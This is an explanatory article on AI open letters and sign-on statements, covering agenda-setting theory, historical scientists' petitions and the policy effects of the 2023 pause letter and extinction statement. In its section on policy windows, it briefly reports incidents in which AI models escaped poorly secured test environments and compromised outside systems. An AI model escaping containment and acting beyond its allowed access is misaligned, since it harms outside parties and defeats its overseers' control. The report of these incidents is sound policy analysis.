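# Open letters and sign-on statements in AI policy

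## What is an open letter, and how does an issue reach the agenda?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, published a short text called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Within a week, more than 1,300 people had signed it.

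Researchers, public figures and companies have published dozens of open letters and sign-on statements about AI since 2015. None has legal force, so any effect they have comes from influencing their readers, who include journalists, officials, and colleagues who recognise the signatories' names.

### Letters, statements, petitions, pledges and declarations

An open letter has a named recipient but is published for everyone to read. In August 2017, the heads of AI and robotics companies wrote one to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular arms. The letter appears in *FLI Open Letters*, the archive of the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that has organised many of the best-known AI letters.

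A sign-on statement has no particular addressee, and its organisers usually keep it short so that people who disagree on many other issues can still sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is one sentence long. It calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not specify who should do what about it.

A petition goes to an authority that could grant the request, and anyone who agrees may sign, so the number of signatures tends to matter more than who signed. In some parliaments, a petition that gets enough signatures triggers a formal procedure, but open letters about AI do not. The British government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers them for debate at 100,000.

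Signatories to a pledge make a commitment about their own conduct. Those who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons promised not to take part in developing or trading them, so outsiders can later check whether they kept that promise. A declaration sets out principles, and its adopters are often organisations or a whole assembly. More than forty organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), among them the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI.

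In practice people use the labels loosely. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), a press release from US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, has "petition" in the headline and "letter" in the text. Time called the one-sentence extinction statement a short open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* is labelled a "statement", but it has an addressee and a request, so it fits the definition of an open letter better. It contains no commitment by the people who signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that the labs should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved, which would have been a pledge if the shared text had included it.

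### Three agendas

An agenda is the list of issues getting serious attention at a given time. The news media, the public and policymakers each have their own agenda, and space on all three is limited. Researchers measure the media's agenda by counting stories and noting how prominently editors placed them, the public's by asking people in surveys which problems matter most, and policymakers' by looking at activity such as hearings and bills.

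Attention to an issue can pass from the news to the public, and then to officials who watch the polls. Officials can also draw news coverage to an issue through a hearing or a minister's speech. A letter can also reach officials without going through the public first. Gottheimer, for example, publicly supported *Pacing the Frontier* a week after it appeared.

The best-known evidence for the step from media to public comes from the 1968 US presidential election. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with what their news sources covered. They drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked which two or three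 things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers collected political coverage from the nine outlets that supplied nearly all of the town's political news: five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks. They sorted the answers and the coverage into 15 categories and separated major news items from minor ones. For example, a television story counted as major if it ran for 45 seconds or more or was among the three lead stories.

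Emphasis in major news items had a correlation of +.967 with voters' judgments, and emphasis in minor items had one of +.979, where +1 is a perfect correlation. These figures rest on few data points, because the paper divides the main issues into only five categories (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). The correlation also varied by outlet. For major items, it was .96 for the *New York Times* and .30 for both *Time* and *Newsweek*.

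McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. A correlation from a single period can't show whether editors taught voters what to care about, editors chose stories they knew voters already cared about, or both were reacting to the same war in Vietnam. They thought the first explanation was the most plausible. Few voters ever saw a candidate in person, so even what they heard from friends came mostly from the news. None of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill, so editors were unlikely to be tailoring their coverage to voters there. But those voters may have shared the worries of the national audience that the editors did have in mind, which weakens this second argument. To establish the direction of influence, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly or run an experiment in which they decide who sees which stories.

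The study tested one rival idea, that voters mainly noticed news about their own side, by comparing their priorities with coverage of the candidate they leaned towards and with the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities tracked the news as a whole more closely.

This theory appeals to people organising letters because it suggests that public attention may follow news coverage. But the coverage in Chapel Hill went on for weeks, and a letter may get only a day or two. The theory also doesn't claim that coverage persuades people. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

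### Framing

Later work complicated that division. As Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research*, researchers moved from studying which issues become prominent to studying which attributes of an issue do. This brought their work close to the study of framing, which means presenting an issue so that one aspect defines the problem. For example, limits on development are the natural remedies if AI is mainly an extinction risk, while taxes and training are more likely if it is mainly a jobs issue.

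Letter-writers compete to frame the issue. In July 2023 more than 1,370 people signed a counter-letter, a text meant to oppose or balance an earlier one, organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing. Taylor (2023) reported that its signatories rejected the prospect of "evil robot overlords" destroying humanity. In July 2026 four groups framed AI in four different ways within sixteen days. Economists presented it as a transformation of the economy in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Three days later, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome tied AI to nuclear weapons, Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A letter led by Microsoft then defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an argument against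 any move by the US government to restrict such models on safety grounds. *Pacing the Frontier*, published four days after the Microsoft letter, was about AI development outrunning human control.

News outlets cover some AI risks more than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms in 31,252 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, though much less so in Israeli and Indian outlets. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about those risks and right-leaning outlets about malicious use. The sample excludes paywalled articles, and the study did not measure how readers interpreted the coverage. Still, it suggests that an organiser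 who wants to talk about extinction will often be dealing with editors who are more interested in other risks.

### Policy windows and fading attention

An issue needs more than public attention to become law. The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three largely independent processes that run in parallel. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists work on proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. In the third, politics shifts with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. When a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, a policy window opens, and people who have invested time and money in a proposal try to push it through. Most windows close unused because attention moves on before anyone can draft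 a solution from scratch. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes how researchers have since also applied the framework to the later stages of policymaking, where an issue already on the agenda can still get stuck.

A letter could act on the problem, the proposal or political will. The open letter of October 13, 2026, in which about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks, tried to act on all three. The problem was a series of incidents in which models had got out of poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026). The proposal was fairly specific, with shared containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. Political will was doubtful. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White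 House accord on voluntary measures with no enforcement mechanism, and four days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient.

Organisers can also time a letter for a window whose date they know. The 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI came out in the week of the UN General Assembly (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, said that the world lacks the tools to pace development and asked the government to help build them. In Kingdon's terms, its signatories were trying to have a proposal ready before alarm opened a window for it.

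Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the American public rarely keeps its attention on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem remains. In the first stage of this "issue-attention cycle", some experts are worried about a problem but most people have not noticed it. The public then discovers the problem with alarm and is cheerfully confident that something can be done. Next, people learn what they would have to give up for real progress, and their interest gradually declines until the issue enters a "post-problem" state, in which interest revives only occasionally.

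Most letters about AI have aimed to bring on the second stage, or to get a demand heard while it lasts. Opponents have more arguments available in the third stage, when people start discussing costs. The Microsoft-led letter made this kind of argument when it warned that reliance on a few closed models would weaken competition. In the fourth stage, a new letter could at most slow the decline in attention.

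New agencies can outlast the public concern that led to their creation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared the cycle with reorganisations of the US government and found that organisational activity peaked during the height of public concern or just after it. AI may not follow the cycle at all, because Downs had in mind problems that stay much the same while the public tires of them, whereas AI keeps changing and producing news.

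### Common knowledge

So far the readers who matter have been outsiders. A letter can also change what the signatories and their colleagues know about one another.

Suppose ten researchers at the same institute each worry privately about the system they are building, and each assumes the other nine do not. Any of them would go to the director if they expected at least five colleagues to back them. But each expects no support, so all ten keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that the others are not worried.

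If someone tells each of the ten, in confidence, that the other nine are worried too, little changes. The first researcher knows that the second is worried, but doesn't know that the second received the same message. As far as the first can tell, the second still feels alone and will say nothing, so the first says nothing either.

A public list with ten signatures removes that obstacle. Each researcher sees the other names, knows that the others have seen theirs, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. This is common knowledge, and it lets each researcher reasonably expect support from five colleagues. It does not guarantee that anyone speaks, since all ten could wait for someone else to start. The researchers also learn nothing new about the system itself from the list.

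Organisers intend open letters to show people that others share their concerns. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and Schulman gave nearly the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. In early 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against what they saw as pressure from the US Department of War to drop limits on military AI. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the government was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Anonymous signatures serve this purpose less well. According to The Hill, six of the 13 current and former AI company employees behind a June 2024 letter on the right to warn the public withheld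 their names, so colleagues could learn that these people existed but not whom to approach.

### The main AI letters, 2015 to 2026

Signatory numbers are approximate. Several texts stayed open for years, so their totals are higher than on the day of publication.

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial; 11,250 signatories.
- July 2015: the same institute asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons; 34,400.
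- 2017: the institute's Asilomar AI Principles set out how to develop AI beneficially; 5,700.
- August 2017: heads of AI and robotics companies asked the UN weapons convention to act on autonomous weapons; 110.
- 2018: in the institute's pledge, signatories refused to help build lethal autonomous weapons; 5,200.
- March 2023: the institute asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4; 31,800.
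- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety asked the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority; hundreds.
- July 2023: BCS asked people to treat AI as a force for good and not as a threat to human existence; 1,370.
- February 2024: The Elders, a group of former statesmen, and the Future of Life Institute asked world leaders to act on ungoverned AI and other global threats; 2,700.
- June 2024: AI company staff asked their employers to allow criticism about risk; 13.
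- September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety and two partners asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026; over 200, by Transformer's count.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it; 134,000.
- Early 2026: Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits on military AI; hundreds.
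- March 2026: a coalition's Pro-Human AI Declaration asked that AI serve people and not replace them; over 40 organisations.
- July 13, 2026: four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson among them, asked for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects; signatories included 16 Nobel laureates.
- July 16, 2026: a Nobel laureates' assembly in Rome asked for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear weapons operations; conference participants.
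- July 24, 2026: Microsoft and others asked the US government to keep open-weight models available; 235 companies, by Willison's count.
- July 28, 2026: AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development; 1,300.
- September 2026: AI experts asked for independent oversight of the leading companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reported; over 100.
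- October 2026: scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body on containment standards and incident reports; 400.

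## What did scientists' public letters achieve before AI?

Physicists and biologists wrote letters about dangerous technologies for decades before the first one about AI, and historians have had time to work out what some of those letters changed. Six well-known cases, from 1939 to the 1980s, differ in whether the signers could carry out the demand themselves.

### Two messages to a president

In the summer of 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard concluded that uranium and graphite could probably sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He wanted to warn the Belgian government, which controlled the Congo's uranium mines, before Germany could get the ore, and he asked Albert Einstein for help. The warning became a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2. It was private and only Einstein signed it, so it was not an open letter, but it is probably the most famous warning a scientist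 has sent to a government.

Einstein asked Roosevelt for less than people tend to remember. In his letter, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces in full, he warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to stay in contact with the physicists, but did not propose a federal programme to build a bomb. The appointee would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments, if necessary by finding private donors.

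On October 11, 1939, Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt's, presented Einstein's letter to the president in person. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, Roosevelt at first worried about funding but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. By October 19 he had set up a committee on uranium with civilian and military members.

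Einstein got the official contact he had asked for, but funding took longer. In a typescript of his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard explained that his group had wanted official recognition mainly because it would help them raise private funds. Funding came up almost by accident at the committee's first meeting, and the committee promised $6,000 for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran a chain-reaction experiment between June 1939 and April 1940. That April, according to the collection *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Einstein wrote again to propose a nonprofit organisation that could raise government or private money for faster, larger-scale work. By November Columbia University had a contract for $40,000.

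The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. Physicists at Columbia had also briefed the Navy in March 1939, according to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. By early 1941 Roosevelt's committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. In Wellerstein's account, the push came from Britain, where a similar committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. It sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. Vannevar Bush and other senior scientists then took the uranium work away from Roosevelt's committee and sped it up.

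The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History disagrees and calls the letter vital, citing the 1939 committee and the 1941 shift from research to development. But the museum mostly infers the letter's influence from the order of events, and Wellerstein has a more specific explanation for the 1941 shift. The letter may have mattered more to the government-funded reactor research at Columbia, which led to the first working reactor in December 1942.

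Szilard tried to reach a president again in July 1945, after Germany's defeat had removed his original reason for wanting the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

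Truman never saw Szilard's petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels, which meant through him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, the army officer Kenneth Nichols, and then Groves, who did not send it to the secretary of war until August. An assistant in the secretary's office filed it as secret. Secrecy had also limited the number of signatures, since most people on the project did not know they were building a bomb. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

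The petition was delayed on its way to Truman, so it is weak evidence of whether he was open to persuasion. Still, people close to the decision had already heard similar arguments and rejected them. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, had refused to pass on a memorandum from Szilard that spring. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, had written that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard himself expected the petition to fail. In a passage quoted in a memoir on Indiana University's website, he recalled thinking that the time had come for scientists "to go on record".

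Few of the signatories continued working in the weapons industry after the war. Some could not get security clearance, and others had moral objections. Gene Dannen, who put the text of the petition online, found government lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. His inference that officials used the lists for retaliation seems reasonable.

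Einstein alone signed the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. It asked for little, and a friend of the president delivered it. The 1945 Szilard petition had 70 signatures, but it asked Truman to restrain the army, and the signatories had to send it through the army.

### Appeals to the world's governments

After the war, scientists could take their warnings to the public. On July 9, 1955, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), but two of them qualified its wording. The text called on mankind to renounce war, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added that he meant war between states. The geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a reduction of armaments only if it was balanced and covered all of them.

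The signatories wanted scientists to meet and assess the danger from weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. They welcomed a ban on nuclear weapons only as a first step, because they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as war broke out.

Scientists could hold a conference without government help if someone paid for it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, wrote to Russell within days and offered to host one. According to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, his only condition was that it take place in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Russell preferred New Delhi, but the Suez crisis prevented a meeting planned there for December 1956, so he went back to Eaton. In July 1957, 23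 people from both sides of the Cold War, nearly all of them scientists, met in Pugwash. Their closing statement called for arms control and a suspension of bomb tests.

Eaton had been holding his own conferences in the village since 1955, and the scientists' meeting was one of many to him. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, uses both sides' papers to show that Eaton and the scientists' leaders wanted different things. Eaton hoped to bring in other intellectuals and criticised US foreign policy in public, while the leaders preferred quiet statements on narrower questions. Eaton paid for the first three meetings in full and helped with two more before the leaders eased him out. Their official history presented him as little more than a source of money and logistics.

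Some international conference would have met in Pugwash that summer even without the manifesto. But regular meetings between Soviet and Western scientists about nuclear weapons seem much less likely without it, because Russell's group supplied the idea and the contacts. Governments on both sides went on preparing for a world war, though Zaidi notes that scholars give the conferences some credit for helping nuclear arms control.

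The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, made a narrower demand in May 1957. With help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, he wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. Pauling, Kamen and colleagues (1957) argued in *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* that every test spread radioactive material across the world and would cause more children to be born with serious defects. They thought an agreement was feasible while only three countries had the bomb, and hoped it would lead to general disarmament.

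More than 2,000 American scientists soon signed Pauling's petition. Pauling (1957) told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a letter asking for another signature, that no organisation was involved. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". Pauling kept collecting names by post, and on January 15, 1958, he presented a petition with 9,235 signatories from around the world to the United Nations, according to the National Library of Medicine. Two years later a Senate subcommittee asked who had helped him gather the signatures. Pauling refused to say because he expected reprisals against his helpers, according to *Anti-Test Campaign*, a June 1960 newspaper report in Papers Past.

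In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Linus Pauling, who had organized a scientists' petition against nuclear testing, received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, but this doesn't prove that the petition led to the treaty.

The declassified US records do not support the claim that scientists' letters led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that public fear of fallout was already strong in 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That May, Eisenhower was considering a pause in testing because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks". The Soviet Union had been calling for a ban since the mid-1950s and announced its own halt in March 1958. The United States, the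 Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing that autumn, but the moratorium collapsed in 1961 during the crisis over Berlin. John F. Kennedy then wanted a treaty partly to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis increased both sides' interest in an agreement. The treaty did not ban underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections.

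Public pressure mattered, but it came from many sources. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, counts it as a key factor in the 1958 moratorium. The central figure in his account is Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found the disarmament group SANE, which introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. Cousins later carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He also proposed the speech that restarted the talks and drafted material for it. Even in this history, which is favourable to the movement, the decisive steps in 1963 came from someone who could talk to both leaders in private.

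The treaty would probably have come without Pauling's petition, though perhaps not without the fear of fallout that the petition helped spread. The treaty also met only part of the demand, because testing continued underground, where it became routine and helped the superpowers develop new weapons. According to a 2013 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, governments presented the treaty as a gesture of peace, so they never had to decide whether the harm from fallout was reason enough to stop testing.

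Paul Rubinson's dissertation *Containing science* reaches a bleaker conclusion about the whole Cold War. It argues that the US government questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments, promoted pro-nuclear experts against those who made technical ones, and consistently defeated both groups. Pauling's treatment fits this pattern, but the end of the superpowers' atmospheric tests fits it less well, because his petition had mainly complained about those tests.

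### Requests to fellow scientists

By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what such bacteria might do outside the laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that July the journal *Science* published a letter whose 11 signatories wrote as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences.

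In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* summarised these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

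Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium and describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories had to follow them to keep their NIH funding.

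The pause very likely would not have happened without the letter. It began when the letter asked for it, and the protests suggest that some laboratories would otherwise have carried on. The letter's effect on the guidelines is less clear, because biologists had already taken their worries to the National Academy in 1973, and some regulation would probably have followed in time.

In 1985 physicists pledged to refuse money from Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. That spring its managers began recruiting university scientists and soon had about 3,000 inquiries. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, a postdoctoral researcher and a graduate student at Cornell, led the campaign against the funding, Physics Today reported. In the text reprinted by the American Physical Society, the signatories promised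 "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that the participation of prestigious universities would give the programme legitimacy just as it was seeking more support in Congress, so they hoped their refusal would also influence Congress.

The pledge required a sacrifice from its signatories, unlike an appeal published that same May, in which more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, called on both superpowers to abandon missile defence (Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985)). About a year into the campaign, the pledge had 6,500 signatories, including 3,700 faculty members. They included 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Physicists more broadly also opposed SDI, by nearly two to one in a telephone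 survey of 549 chosen at random (Physics Today, 1986). A rival group in favour of the programme had about 90 scientists.

Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals but disliked the pledge, and in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressuring colleagues over what they chose to research. Congress kept funding SDI with billions of dollars a year, though less than Reagan asked for. The government never built the shield, but technical difficulties, cost and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain that.

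### Why biologists complied with the Berg letter

Berg's group and the SDI campaigners could both do what they were asking of others, but more people were available to do the SDI campaigners' work in their place. In 1974 only a few laboratories had the new technique, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed it, were among the signatories. If they and their close colleagues stopped, most of the research stopped. Anyone who carried on would have had to deal with those same colleagues as reviewers, and with the NIH, which paid for most of this research in the United States. SDI's managers could still find other researchers. Even at the top 20 departments, 43% of the faculty had not signed, and most of the money went to defence companies and government laboratories.

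Voluntary restraint can fail even when few laboratories are involved. Early in 1939, before the letter to Roosevelt, Szilard tried to get the handful of groups studying uranium fission in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results secret from Germany. He and Enrico Fermi held back their own papers for a while, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published, and Columbia then decided to publish everything. Fermi thought secrecy made no sense once the French results were out. By contrast, a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have added one risk without making everyone else's caution pointless.

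The moratorium was also easy to accept. It covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and a conference was already planned to review it. No company was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA, so nobody had to give up revenue. People often compare the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training with Asilomar, but most of the people who signed the call did not work at the laboratories they were asking to stop.

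## Did the two AI letters of 2023 change government policy?

No AI laboratory paused in response to either of the two best-known letters about AI. Within eight months of the first letter, however, the British government had hosted an international summit and founded an institute to test AI models, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order, and EU lawmakers were adding rules for the most capable models to their AI Act. Some of the officials behind these steps cited a letter. But ChatGPT had also given them reason to act, and the AI companies' own chief executives were urging them to, so identifying the letters' effect takes some care.

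### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. The letter is dated March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and news outlets reported it on March 29.

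The signatories wanted all key developers to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and they wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

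Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used in a training run, so that a pause would apply to runs above some threshold.

The letter also contained a second, less remembered set of demands. The signatories wanted developers to work with policymakers on regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. The institute expected this work to take much longer than six months, but hoped the call for a pause would help "channel the political will". Governments later adopted versions of several of these measures.

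More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Some of the early names were false. The total passed 30,000 within six months but had reached only 31,810 by 2026.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, still worked at Google and avoided criticising any company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for many years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because, he wrote in TIME, the letter asked for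 too little. He said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium.

The institute believed the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. No lab made that commitment. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but the letter had demanded a verifiable pause by all the key developers. On September 25, three days after the six months ran out, Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) cited the investment as an example of the race continuing despite the warnings.

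### The one-sentence statement

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, consists of one sentence about extinction and makes no demands. It was kept short because, as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fortune, longer statements can bury the main message and "people might object to small details". Hendrycks hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies.

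About 350 people had signed at launch, according to ABC7 News' *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed each name by email or personal contact. The statement did not call for a pause, which lab leaders might have objected to, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. So did Hinton, who had left Google at the start of the month. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak did not sign the second, and the press release notes that Meta's leaders did not either.

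Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted the chief executives, because the sentence did not limit their future options. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing, as critics of the pause letter had also argued. But the Center for AI Safety had a different aim from the Future of Life Institute. It wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* in 2025 that it had meant the statement to establish a consensus about the risks. The statement did well by that measure, since its signatories included the two most cited computer scientists and the heads of three leading labs.

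### How to trace a letter's influence

A policy that follows a letter may have nothing to do with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the two letters, then Biden's executive order and the British summit and safety institute, and concludes that fear of losing control of AI is a concrete driver of state policy. That may be true, but the order of events doesn't show it, because the order would have been the same if ChatGPT had alarmed the signatories and the officials separately and the signatories had written something first.

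Knowing what an official was already planning before a letter came out helps show whether the letter changed anything. If the official then cites the letter, the purpose of the citation matters, because politicians like to quote eminent scientists in support of decisions they have already made. An official can also take an idea from a letter without mentioning it. In that case, the best clue is a policy detail that the letter demanded and few other people were suggesting at the time.

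Most of the internal government papers from 2023 are still closed, so for now the evidence of the letters' influence consists mainly of dates, speeches and a few interviews. Historians of the 1963 test ban could check public explanations against declassified records.

### Brussels

The clearest response to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from twelve members of the European Parliament, who published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* on April 17, 2023. They shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention, but they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause.

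Two of the twelve politicians, Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, and most of the others were negotiating it for their parties, from the Greens to the conservatives. The group promised to add rules to the act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build products such as ChatGPT. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

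The lawmakers who cited the letter largely kept their promise about the EU's AI Act, which they had the power to do. In June 2023 the Parliament added requirements for general-purpose AI to its version. Later negotiations added a stricter category for models that might pose systemic risks, initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the act became law in 2024. The connection between the letter and the law is therefore documented.

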